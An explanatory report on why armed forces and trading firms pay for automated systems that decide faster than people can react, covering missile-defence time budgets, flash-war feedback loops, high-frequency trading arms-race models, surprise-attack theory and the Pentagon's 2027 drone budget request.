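# Military and market demand for AI that decides faster than humans can react

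## What it means to decide faster than a person can react

Armed forces and trading firms use automated systems that respond to events before a person could. A warship's air defence system can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for a human command. A trading program can detect a price change on one exchange and place an order on another before anyone watching notices it. Neither kind of system is new. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries have had automatic air and missile defences since at least the 1980s.

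Reaction time is the delay between a signal and a person's first response, about a quarter of a second for the simplest tasks. Latency is the delay between an event and a machine's response, which in trading is thousandths or millionths of a second.

People who worry about this gap usually reason in five steps:

1. Being first pays. In a missile defence or a race for a price the slower side loses, so even a small gain in speed is worth money.
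2. The buyers are rich. Defence ministries and trading firms can afford to pay for that gain, and so they shape what engineers build.
3. Rivals force each other to adopt. Once one side automates, the others have to follow, including those who would rather keep people in charge.
4. People cannot supervise at that speed. Whoever is supposed to be watching learns of a mistake after the machine has made it.
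5. Interacting machines then fail quickly. Two automated systems, each reacting to the other, can do great damage before anybody steps in.

Scharre gives nearly the whole chain in his interview, but he thinks the shift might take several decades. He describes armed forces as conservative institutions that do not really know what works until they fight a war.

Any of the five can fail while the rest hold. The first failed when the US Navy had an autonomous missile but did not find much use for it. In a 2018 talk, Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, Scharre described this anti-ship missile of the 1980s, which could fly a search pattern and look for Soviet ships by itself. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. People familiar with the missile told him that it was hard to justify firing an expensive, single-use weapon without knowing where the ships were.

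The second step is also easy to overstate. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) points out that scholars commonly look for unusually rapid growth in military spending or forces before they call a rivalry an arms race. Scharre used a threshold from Michael D. Wallace, who in 1979 put the growth of military budgets in an arms race at more than 10 per cent a year, against a historical average of 4 to 5 per cent. He used an estimate of $5 billion for American defence research on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is out of date, but rivals can still race in speed without racing in spending, because a navy that already owns a defence system with an automatic mode can react faster by switching that mode on.

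### Where the idea comes from

The fourth step is the oldest. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, put it to an American scientific audience in December 1959 and printed it in *Science* the following May. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, was answering people who thought that a machine must stay under human control because humans had built it and could always intervene. His reply was that control in theory may be worthless in practice. A driver who sees a wall and reaches for the brake may already have hit it. (At 100 km/h a car covers about 7 metres in a quarter of a second, before the driver's foot has begun to move.)

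His better argument is that even an operator with a working off switch can lack the information to use it in time. Human action depends on feedback, because we act, see what happened and then correct. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because they can no longer sense where their legs are. Similarly, if a machine handles its data faster than the operator can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

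Wiener's warning also covered slow processes. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The danger is that harm builds up before people understand the situation, which can happen over months as well as milliseconds. Wiener also expected learning machines to take part in "push-button war". He thought they would have to train on war games, for lack of real wars to learn from, and that a machine could then win on points at the cost of national survival.

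The idea that acting first gives an advantage owes most of its military standing to John Boyd, an American colonel who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. The side that completes the cycle sooner changes the situation while the other is still making sense of it, so the slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. Officers call this getting inside the enemy's decision cycle. In Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, a participant in four futuristic war games recalled often hearing the idea used to argue for unmanned systems. The participant found it persuasive at first, but later came to doubt a doctrine that put digital speed ahead of trust and resilience.

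Boyd's advantage is relative, though. A headquarters that replans in two days beats one that needs three, without any machine having to outpace human reflexes. The loop also depends on its second stage, in which a commander works out what the observations mean. Homeland Security Newswire's *Untying the Ooda Loop* relays the criticism that the American military is now squeezing this stage out. In this account, software first merges observing and orienting into instant recognition. Eventually only "predict-act" remains, a one-way arrow from a forecast to an attack, with the algorithm's confidence score as the arrow's magnitude. This removes the feedback through which the loop corrects itself, the same kind of failure Wiener saw in ataxia.

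Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense under Barack Obama and briefly under Donald Trump, supplied the third step. *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) reported that in March 2016 he worried publicly about "a competitor that is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". According to the Daily Herald, he said the United States would not hand lethal decisions to a machine and would give machines authority only in matters that move faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. In his best-known remark, which Scharre quotes in both the 2021 article and the 80,000 Hours interview, Work asked how the United States would respond if a rival went over to "Terminators" and these turned out to decide faster, "even if they're bad".

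The question matters because it applies even if the machines' decisions are worse. Speed would then have to make up for poor judgement, and whether it can depends on the task. A mediocre decision to shoot at an incoming missile is better than a good one made after impact, but in a border crisis a mediocre decision to shoot may start a war. Scharre thinks that people and machines together would decide best, and he names speed as one way machines outdo people. He calls the resulting pressure a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which many of the measures one state takes for its safety make others less safe.

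"Hyperwar" is a more recent term for where the pressure might lead. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, head of the AI company SparkCognition, wrote about it in a US Naval Institute magazine in 2017. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) described it as swarms of weapons deciding in real time, independently of people. SMA (2021), a Pentagon assessment programme, summarised a later session in which the two men expected hyperwar to cut the time for a complete OODA loop to nearly zero. Husain sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in these predictions.

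The term "battlefield singularity" comes from Chinese military writing, and English readers know it mainly from Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). It means the point at which human minds can no longer keep up with the tempo of combat. Kania attributes the idea to "certain" thinkers in the People's Liberation Army, found no settled doctrine behind it, and described the army as still at an early stage of speculation and experiment. Much of the excitement came from AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but Go, unlike combat, involves no hidden information or jamming. She also thought that the army's habit of keeping decisions at the top could either encourage or discourage the use of AI, since leaders who distrust their subordinates may prefer machines or may distrust machines too. Both terms are forecasts and are not based on measurements of how fast anyone fights.

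### A scale of times

No signal travels faster than light, which sets a lower limit on how quickly any system can react. In laboratory tests, a person takes about a quarter of a second to press a single button when a single light comes on. With several lights and a button for each, reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so each doubling adds roughly the same amount of time. Psychologists call this Hick's law, after W. E. Hick, who published it in 1952.

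| Time | What fits into it |
|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond (a billionth of a second) | Light travels 30 centimetres |
| 1 microsecond (a millionth) | Light travels 300 metres; the quickest trading systems work on this scale |
| 4 milliseconds (thousandths) | Light covers 1,200 kilometres, roughly the distance from Chicago to the exchanges around New York |
| 0.25 seconds | A person's simple reaction |
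| About 0.5 seconds | A person's choice among some ten practised responses |
| 28 to 92 seconds | A low-flying missile's run from a ship's radar horizon to the ship |
| Minutes | What national leaders have for deciding on a warning of nuclear attack, according to Scharre |

Deliberation takes no fixed amount of time. How long a person needs to judge whether a blip is an airliner depends on what else there is to check, and more time can always be useful. The laboratory figures are therefore only minimums. We can use them to identify when human involvement is impossible, but they are little help in judging when it is any good. A simple reaction takes 250,000 microseconds, and if a system must respond sooner than that, no training, staffing or screen design will let a person decide before it does.

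### Three things called speed

People arguing about machine speed often conflate reacting within a second, answering within seconds or minutes, and handling more cases in a day. Only the need to react within a second makes human approval physically impossible.

Trading on fresh prices is the clearest case of deciding faster than a person can react. Computer attack and defence can also be a case. The Center for Public Integrity's *Twilight of the human hacker* reports that the American military's IKE programme, which began under another name in 2012 and went into use in 2018, offered moves in fractions of a second, much faster than human hackers. Scharre has done much to popularise the fear of a "flash war", an escalation between automated systems too quick for people to stop. He told a Carnegie Council audience that such a war is probably not very plausible between physical machines, because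 ships and vehicles move slowly enough that people could at least begin to react, and that he was more worried about cyberspace.

When a decision is due within seconds or minutes, a person can approve it, but it is unclear how meaningful that approval is. Automation can also give people more time to decide. In nuclear warning, Scharre sees a legitimate case for machines that collect and check data faster, because leaders would have more of their few minutes left to think.

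Decision-support systems, which propose targets or plans for a person to approve, mostly increase the volume of cases handled in a day. Suppose a program proposes 100 targets a day and one officer reviews them in an eight-hour shift. The officer has 4.8 minutes for each. At 1,000 targets a day, that falls to 29 seconds, but ten officers sharing the work would again have 4.8 minutes per target. No physical limit prevents an army from adding the other nine, so leaving one officer to review all 1,000 is a staffing choice, even if the army attributes it to the pace of modern war.

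This kind of speed still changes human control. In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) argues that algorithms increasingly determine which information commanders see and which courses of action look feasible in the time they have, while formal authority remains unchanged. In a 2017 interview with Joint Force Quarterly, Work said the point was to achieve effects on the battlefield faster, which depends on the transport, the data links and the weapons as well as the decision.

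### The time budget of a ship under attack

Missile defence is the standard military example. The curve of the Earth limits how far away a radar can detect a target. For a radar at height *h*₁ and a target at height *h*₂, both in metres, the horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), allowing for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile 5 metres above it, the horizon is 27.6 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it takes less than 28 seconds.

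The ship cannot use all of this. In this example, it has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres out, its interceptor averages 700 metres per second, and the radar and software need 5 seconds to form a reliable track and 5 more to identify it. These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe a particular ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to ship | 92.1 s | 27.6 s |
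| Less the last 5 km | 16.7 s | 5.0 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 7.1 s | 7.1 s |
| Less detection and tracking | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Less identification | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Left for a decision | 58.3 s | 5.5 s |

A crew has nearly a minute to respond to the slower missile, enough to query the track and ask a colleague, but only 5.5 seconds for the faster one. A sailor could certainly press a button in that time, which is over twenty simple reaction times, but could not find out whether pressing it was right. If four fast missiles arrive at once and one person has to handle them in turn, that person has less than a second and a half for each.

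A faster missile reduces the time for a second shot even more than for the first. Suppose the crew wants to fire, take 3 seconds to see whether the interceptor has hit, and fire again if it has missed. Against the slower missile, the crew must launch the first interceptor within 54 seconds of the missile appearing, which leaves about 44 seconds to decide once the track is identified. Against the faster one, the crew would have to launch 9 seconds before the missile crosses the horizon, so the ship has to fire both interceptors together or rely on one.

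Some of this pressure comes from the radar's position. A radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 kilometres, which gives 13 minutes' warning of the slower missile and almost 4 of the faster. A navy can therefore spend money on seeing farther instead of deciding faster, at least where it can keep an aircraft up and a data link working. The Center for Public Integrity reports predictions of missiles flying at several miles per second, too fast for unaided human decisions, but whether a person would have time to decide also depends on how far away the missile is when it is first detected.

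### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop if the machine must wait for their approval before each action, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop if they cannot intervene once it has started. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action once activated, so a person can be on the loop or out of it.

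One system can move between these roles. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the Phalanx gun, the Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Aegis all have automatic modes, and that at least 30 countries operated such systems. A person usually decides on each shot. Crews keep the automatic mode for wartime, when more missiles could arrive than people can handle one by one. In that mode a person still decides, but earlier and for a whole class of incoming targets, defined by height, speed and radar signature.

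How much harm a human on the loop can prevent depends partly on how many actions the machine completes before the human stops it. If the machine takes *r* actions per second and the supervisor needs *t* seconds to notice a fault, understand it and hit the switch, that number is *r* × *t*. A gun crew may stop its system after one wrong shot, but that shot may have hit an airliner. A trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second has sent 10,000 by the time a very alert supervisor stops it after ten seconds. As Wiener saw, noticing and understanding the fault take up most of *t*, while the reflex takes only a quarter of a second.

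Americans for Responsible Innovation's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further and claims that on-the-loop supervision collapses into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. It attributes this to short decision windows and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. "Collapses" is a strong word for an effect that must vary with the task and that people have measured in trials. Official language is also looser than the debate suggests. Senior American officers often say that humans will stay in the loop, but Scharre notes that this is not official US policy. The Chinese writers Kania reads also keep a human commander. In their battlefield singularity, the commander moves from in the loop to on it, keeping final authority without taking part in each decision.

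Taking people out of the loop isn't always about speed. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that hunts for enemy radars, can loiter over a wide area for up to two and a half hours and attack what it finds. That is long enough to consult a person, but the Harpy is useful because its owner doesn't need to know where the radars are.

### The trading terms

On an electronic exchange, the order book is the list of standing offers to buy or sell a share, each at a stated price. Many of these offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and who earn the difference between the two prices. For example, a market maker might offer to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01. Anyone can then trade at once, at a price one cent worse than the $100.00 midpoint. Liquidity is how much people can trade this way without moving the price much.

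Now some public news makes the share worth $100.05. The market maker's offer to sell at $100.01 is out of date, so its computer sends a message to cancel it. Other traders' computers have seen the same news and send orders to buy. If a buyer's order reaches the exchange before the cancellation, the buyer gains 4 cents a share at the market maker's expense, which is called latency arbitrage. Both sides have the same information and would agree on the new price, so the profit depends on speed rather than better judgement, and even a tiny lead is enough. High-frequency trading is the broader term for automated trading that depends on responding within microseconds or milliseconds, and it includes market makers who need the speed to cancel in time.

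People are too slow to take part in such a race. They write the program beforehand, set limits on what it may buy and sell, and watch it trade. When many programs react to one another's orders at once, a price can plunge and recover within minutes or less. This is called a flash crash, and the best-known one happened in May 2010. Two safeguards act faster than a human supervisor can. A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move past a set limit, and a kill switch stops one automated system or cancels all its orders at once. A circuit breaker needs an exchange or regulator with power over every trader in the market. Scharre objects to applying the idea to war because no such authority exists over armies.

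## Theoretical models of why rivals buy speed

The best worked-out model of why rivals pay for speed comes from Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They describe a race between a market maker trying to cancel a quote and other traders trying to trade on it. The race arises, they argue, because exchanges ordinarily handle messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the first message takes the whole profit.

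### The race to trade on public news

The model removes the usual reasons for a market maker to charge a spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. There is one share, and a public signal shows everyone its exact value at every moment. Nobody has inside information, and a trader who ends up holding the share can always sell it for what it is worth. Competition between market makers ought to shrink the spread to nothing. It doesn't, because of what happens when news arrives:

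1. One firm acts as market maker. It offers to buy one share and to sell one share, each at a price half the spread away from the share's value. Investors arrive at random, and each pays the market maker that half-spread.
2. At random moments, news moves the value by more than the half-spread, so one of the two offers is now out of date.
3. The market maker sends a message to cancel the old offer. Every other fast firm sends an order to trade against it, which traders call sniping.
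4. If *N* firms are equally fast, chance decides whose message arrives first, so the market maker cancels in time only once in *N* races.

A firm can choose to be the market maker or a sniper, so in equilibrium both roles must earn the same. Let *I* be the half-spreads that investors pay each second, and let *P*, the prize, be the profit available each second from out-of-date offers. With *N* firms, the market maker earns *I* − *P*(*N* − 1)/*N*, and each sniper earns *P*/*N*. These are equal only if *I* = *P*, whatever the number of firms. With fewer rivals, a market maker more often withdraws an out-of-date offer in time, but it also gives up a better chance of winning as a sniper, and the two effects cancel.

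Suppose that being fast costs each firm *c* per second. Firms keep entering until each firm's share of the prize just covers that cost, so *P*/*N* = *c*. Total spending on speed, *Nc*, therefore equals the prize, which equals what investors pay.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten investors arrive each second and that news moves the value by 1 cent twice a second. If the half-spread is *h* cents, investors pay 10*h* per second. A sniper gains 1 − *h* from each jump, because it trades at the market maker's price, which is *h* from the old value. Setting what investors pay equal to the total gain from sniping, 10*h* = 2(1 − *h*), gives *h* = 1/6 cent and a prize of 5/3 cents per second. If speed costs each firm 1/6 cent per second, ten firms enter, one as market maker and nine as snipers. Each sniper wins a tenth of the prize, or 1/6 cent. The market maker collects 5/3 cents from investors,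 loses nine tenths of that to snipers and also keeps 1/6 cent. Each firm therefore just covers its cost, and the ten together spend on speed the full 5/3 cents that investors pay.

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off. If all ten firms in the example kept their old equipment, they would still tie, and each would earn 1/6 cent per second without paying for speed. But a single sniper that upgraded would win every race and earn 1.5 cents per second until the market maker widened its spread. All ten firms therefore upgrade and end up earning nothing.

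Investors pay the same half-spread whether all ten firms are fast or all ten are slow. A summary by the Richmond Fed concludes that investors ultimately bear the cost of speed, which is right about who pays, but cheaper speed would not reduce their bill. The equation for the half-spread contains neither the firms' latency nor the price of their equipment:

| Change to the example | Half-spread (cents) | Prize (cents per second) | Firms |
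|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 1.67 | 10 |
| Every firm becomes ten times faster at the same cost | 0.17 | 1.67 | 10 |
| Speed costs half as much | 0.17 | 1.67 | 20 |
| News arrives twice as often | 0.29 | 2.86 | 17 |

Faster technology shortens each race without shrinking the prize, so the equipment that won last year is the minimum needed to compete this year. This fits the exchange records from 2005 to 2011 that Budish and colleagues examined, in which chances to profit became much briefer but no less profitable. They would therefore change the exchange's rule so that it collects orders for a fraction of a second and clears them together, instead of taxing or banning fast equipment.

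The race makes large trades more expensive per share than small ones, even though nobody in the model knows anything that the market maker doesn't. Suppose the market maker offers a second share, and only two of the ten investors who arrive each second want it. Snipers will take the second share at every jump, as they do the first. The half-spread on the second share must therefore satisfy 2*h* = 2(1 − *h*), which gives half a cent, three times the half-spread on the first.

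One weakness of the model is its assumption that any firm can buy the same speed at the same price, which leaves firms with no profit. A firm with a patent or the only good site for a radio mast could stay ahead and keep part of the prize as profit, so spending on speed would be less than what investors pay.

Kuhle (2022), in *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*, disputes where the price jumps come from. Budish and colleagues assume that a price moves on one exchange before a matching price moves on another. In Kuhle's model, a large investor causes the gap by splitting an order between two exchanges. The two halves arrive at different times, so a fast trader who sees the first execute can buy ahead of the second. His example is an investor in Albany, whose messages take an average of 51 milliseconds to reach New York and 103 to reach Chicago, with wide random variation. A fast firm can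 send a message between the two cities in about 4 milliseconds. When the investor sends both halves at the same moment, they arrive far enough apart to be exploited 96 per cent of the time. If the investor could mark both to execute 150 milliseconds after sending, they would execute together more than 99 per cent of the time.

If Kuhle is right, much of the profit from speed comes from badly timed orders, and investors could keep it by using a better type of order, the timed order. But a timed order doesn't protect a market maker when a central bank announces an interest rate, because no investor's order caused the price jump. Both explanations can be true, and how much of the profit each accounts for has to be measured.

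### Fear of the other side's first strike

Trading firms compete for money that investors keep supplying, and a firm that loses too often can leave the business. States can't leave, and they fear attack. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic analysis of this fear, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. He asks whether two rational sides, neither of which wants a war, can still drive each other to attack because each fears what the other fears. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks that the other thinks he is.

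Schelling asked whether this regress could produce a "multiplier" effect, with small initial probabilities of attack feeding on one another. A linear version, simpler than his own and with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. Suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of fear that the other will attack adds half a point to that chance. The 2 points add 1, that 1 adds a half, and so on, up to a total of 4 per cent. If each point of fear adds 0.9 points, the total is 20 per cent. If each adds a full point or more, the total rises until war is certain.

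Fear of attack spreads between rivals more easily when being struck first is much worse than striking first. Suppose a government loses nothing in peace, 100 in a war its rival starts, and 60 in a war it starts itself. Attacking means a certain loss of 60, while waiting means an expected loss of 100 times the probability that the rival will attack, so attacking is better once that probability exceeds 60 per cent. If a surprise attack could destroy most of the rival's forces, the loss from starting the war might be only 20, and the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. If both sides hid their forces well, that loss might be 95, and the government would do better by attacking only if it was more than 95 per cent sure that its rival would attack.

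So the danger comes from vulnerability, and a faster trigger is only one answer to it. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* calls instead for forces that can survive an attack and so "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash. Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* (1980) applies the same reasoning to limits on missile numbers. Contrary to common views about disarmament, a higher limit may be safer because the victim of a surprise attack has more missiles left. If each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the enemy's, 20 missiles fired at 20 leave about 10 to retaliate with, while 200 fired at 200 leave about 100.

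Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, apply these Cold War ideas to autonomous weapons and distinguish two kinds of instability. In an arms race, one side's deployment provokes the other's, which provokes a larger one from the first. In a crisis, the available weapons give a side an advantage if it attacks before it has had time to collect information. The first kind of instability can lead to the second. They cite missiles with several warheads, which came out of the nuclear arms race and greatly increased fears of a first strike. Those fears increased the pressure to launch on warning, 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads arrived.

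Altmann and Sauer begin their case for a race in speed with the radio link. A remotely piloted drone has to send its picture to an operator and wait for a command. Through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, the distance alone adds almost half a second to that exchange, about twice a person's simple reaction time. A drone that needs no link avoids this delay. The parts are also easy to get because civilian industry makes them. The price of lidar, the laser sensor that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Altmann and Sauer add that states respond to guesses about a rival's progress as well as to what they can see of it. Autonomy is hard to observe because it is largely a matter of software, and a drone that waits for permission can look exactly like one that doesn't.

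Altmann and Sauer go further than their evidence when they bring in Robert Work's worry about a rival more willing to delegate authority to machines. They read him as saying that the race for speed will inexorably lead to delegating lethal decisions to machines, but he said that the United States would have to decide how best to compete and that the Pentagon had not fully figured this out. They also mention that autonomous weapons might fire on their own side faster than anyone could intervene. That risk gives commanders a selfish reason to keep people in charge, even if they care nothing for treaties.

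In 2019 the political scientist Michael Horowitz treated higher speed and weaker human control as separate characteristics of autonomous weapons. The distinction is useful when applying Schelling's test. A ship whose defences react faster is harder to sink by surprise, so a rival gains less by striking first. A swarm that could destroy an air force on the ground before the pilots reached their aircraft would make striking first more attractive, even if a general had approved every target. Defences can also have this effect. Cold War strategists worried that a missile shield too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a victim had left after a first strike.

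### False alarms and the time to check them

Schelling's players have to estimate how likely an attack is, and a warning system gives them much of their evidence. When real attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, and an alarm's value depends on how well people can check it. In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 alerts, one of which is real. Reviewers always recognise the real one, but when they have less time, they let more of the 999 false ones through.

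| Time to review each alert | False alerts that get through | Chance that an alert that gets through is real | Chance of responding in time to the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 9% | 80% |
| 1 minute | 100 | 1% | 95% |

Cutting the review from ten minutes to one raises the chance of a timely response by 45 percentage points but produces 99 more responses to false alerts. The shorter review is worth it only if missing the real attack is at least 220 times as bad as responding to a false one (99 divided by 0.45). That is plausible for a warship firing interceptors into empty sky, since a ship and its crew are worth more than 220 interceptors. The answer may change if some of the false alerts are airliners. If the response is a nuclear launch, no government could accept responding to even the single false alert in the top row, and safety depends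 on somebody doubting the alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

The table also separates two kinds of software that could be advertised as making decisions faster. Software that checks sensor data faster would improve both the accuracy and the timing, and Scharre sees a case for it in nuclear warning. Software that responds without the review only moves a country down the table.

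In a crisis, the people reviewing alerts have more of them to check and less time for each. A frightened rival disperses its aircraft and turns on its radars, which sets off more alerts on the other side. The reviewers there come to share the fear of attack that Schelling described, which makes them quicker to believe that an alert is real.

### When a flash war grows and when it dies out

In Scharre's flash war, both sides have removed human review. One side's system detects something ambiguous and takes a protective step, which might be jamming a radar. The rival's system classifies the jamming as hostile and responds. The first system treats that response as confirmation of a threat and escalates. By the time commanders understand what is happening, the systems have responded to each other many times, and to each commander the enemy appears to have been attacking for some time.

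Whether such a loop grows depends on its gain, the size of each response relative to the action that provoked it. If the gain is 0.5, an opening move of size 1 leads to actions that total 2, with responses shrinking toward zero. At a gain of 0.9, the total is 10. At 1.1, each response is larger than the last, and nothing inside the loop stops the growth. The linear version of Schelling's argument uses the same sum, applied to fears instead of weapons.

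Whether an exchange between two sides grows or dies out depends on the product of their gains. Suppose one side's system answers with 1.5 times what it receives and the other's with half. Each round trip multiplies the exchange by 0.75, so it dies out even though one side is aggressive. If the cautious side raises its gain to 0.8, the product is 1.2 and the exchange grows. A sufficiently restrained side can therefore stop a flash war without an agreement, but until the exchange ends it has to absorb more than it returns.

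Speed determines how many rounds take place before a person can intervene, but it is not part of the gain. If a loop grows by 10 per cent a round, the exchange will be nearly 14,000 times its original size after 100 rounds. Two programs attacking each other's networks might complete that many in the ten seconds people need to intervene, at a tenth of a second per round. Two groups of ships that need ten minutes a round would complete only six rounds in an hour, and the exchange would grow by 77 per cent. This is why Scharre worries more about cyberspace than about ships and vehicles. In practice, the growth would stop at some point because weapons and targets run out. If the gain is below 1, faster machines only end the exchange sooner.

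The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* adds a second route, in which people stay in the loop but defer to the machine. In its example, a system reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land along the Polish-Lithuanian border, and offers several responses. Commanders would have only minutes, too little time to verify the report, so they would approve what the system proposed. The essay warns that this kind of human oversight may delay escalation without preventing it. Human review adds a pause to each round of the feedback loop, but it lowers the loop's gain only if commanders sometimes refuse, and lowering the gain matters more than the pause.

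The example is less convincing on the need for speed. The gap is about 65 kilometres across, so a column of tanks driving at 30 kilometres an hour would need over two hours to cross it. A commander might want to respond within minutes, but the tanks don't impose that deadline. The essay also doesn't estimate the gain. It predicts escalation because a system built to maximise its chance of winning may treat escalation as the best immediate move, as in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But hostile states face each other repeatedly, and players who expect to meet again can often sustain restraint if each can see what the other did. That condition is doubtful for weapons whose autonomy is hidden in their software.

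### What happens after the first exchange

All the military models cover only the start of a war, either who strikes first or how two systems exchange attacks, and treat the result as the outcome of the whole war. Countries have often launched successful surprise attacks and then lost the war. Japan crippled the American battleships at Pearl Harbor in a single morning in 1941 and surrendered less than four years later. Germany's surprise attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 also ended in defeat. The clearest exception is Israel's destruction of most of Egypt's air force on the first morning of the 1967 war, which largely decided that war. Nuclear war might be another. But most wars last long enough for factories, allies and replacements to matter more than the opening minutes.

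Even within a battle, the decision is usually a small part of the delay. In a hypothetical case, a headquarters takes 24 hours to mount an attack: 6 to analyse reports, 4 for commanders and lawyers to agree on a plan, and 14 to move fuel, ammunition and aircraft. Software that did the analysis instantly would cut the total to 18 hours, and no further improvement in that software would reduce it more.

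Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues more broadly that organisations slow down the decision-making that machines speed up. Borrowing from economics, he divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement about which outcomes are worth having, and action. AI makes prediction easier, but a program that predicts rain can't determine how much you mind getting wet. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable. Companies have both because contracts, standards and laws keep their environment fairly stable. War destroys that stability because opponents lie, conditions change, and allies and ministries disagree about what they are fighting for.

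Lindsay notes that machine learning works best when the pattern it has learned changes slowly, so if AI speeds up war, it undermines one of the conditions it depends on. He also revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and that the armed forces flew programmers out to ships by helicopter to make them. Nobody could make such repairs during a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, or test the software under realistic conditions beforehand.

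Lindsay expects armed forces that adopt AI to need more people, since people have to maintain the data, adjust the system when the enemy does something new and settle disputes over who may use it. An enemy who can't beat the machines might also avoid fighting them and instead drag out the war or attack civilians. Armed forces could then win small engagements quickly but fight longer wars.

This objection is much stronger against the idea of whole wars at machine speed than against buying fast machines. Lindsay accepts that automation works where a task is stable and well defined. Stopping a missile close to a ship is about as well defined as combat gets, because there are few kinds of target and physics limits what they can do. The interceptors are also already in their launchers, so there is no 14-hour wait for fuel. Parnas's doubts apply there too, but a navy can test a ship's defences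 against target drones, and no such test is possible for a nuclear exchange. The imaginary headquarters would also gain an advantage in Boyd's sense from its 18-hour cycle if its opponent still needed 24 hours, even if humans did all the work in those 18 hours.

Lindsay's account of AI as prediction is somewhat dated, since AI agents now carry out several steps of a task in a row and can take over more of the staff work between a report and a plan. But they can't settle disagreements about what a government wants from a war, which Lindsay identifies as one of the main sources of delay.

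The belief that speed wins is enough to drive a race, and governments can hold that belief for decades without a war to test it. Lindsay predicts that commercial successes in AI will feed fears about a shifting balance of power and raise defence spending, whether or not the systems work as their makers hope. Contractors and the officials who back a programme benefit directly, while everyone else shares the cost if it disappoints. A defence ministry can therefore keep paying for speed even if its own organisation is too slow to use it.

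## What militaries and trading firms spend on fast automated decisions

The largest published sums come from the Pentagon. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, it asked for about $74 billion for drones and defences against them. Most of the drone money is for large numbers of cheap drones, some of which people would fly by remote control. Trading firms spend far less, but the machines they buy react faster than a person can.

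### What the Pentagon asked for

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) requests $74 billion in two parts. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The larger part is $53.6 billion for "drone dominance", which covers drones that work together, defences against enemy autonomous systems, supplying forces under attack, preparing units, and bulk purchases to encourage manufacturers to expand. The other $20.6 billion is for single-use attack drones, defences against small drones, uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighters, and the MQ-25 tanker drone. The two parts make up about 5 per cent of a $1.5 trillion defence request.

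The $53.6 billion would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a little-known office that tests drones with special forces. The group received $225.9 million in 2026, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, so its budget would grow 237-fold. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the new figure $1 billion higher and says the increase appears to be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office.

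Much of this growth reflects a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request puts all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, under coordinated oversight for the first time. Acting comptroller Jules Hurst gave a more useful comparison at the budget's launch, saying that spending on drones and counter-drone systems would triple, which implies about $25 billion in 2026 (Department of War, *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*). The group would also have up to five years to spend its share, which is $10.7 billion a year if spread evenly.

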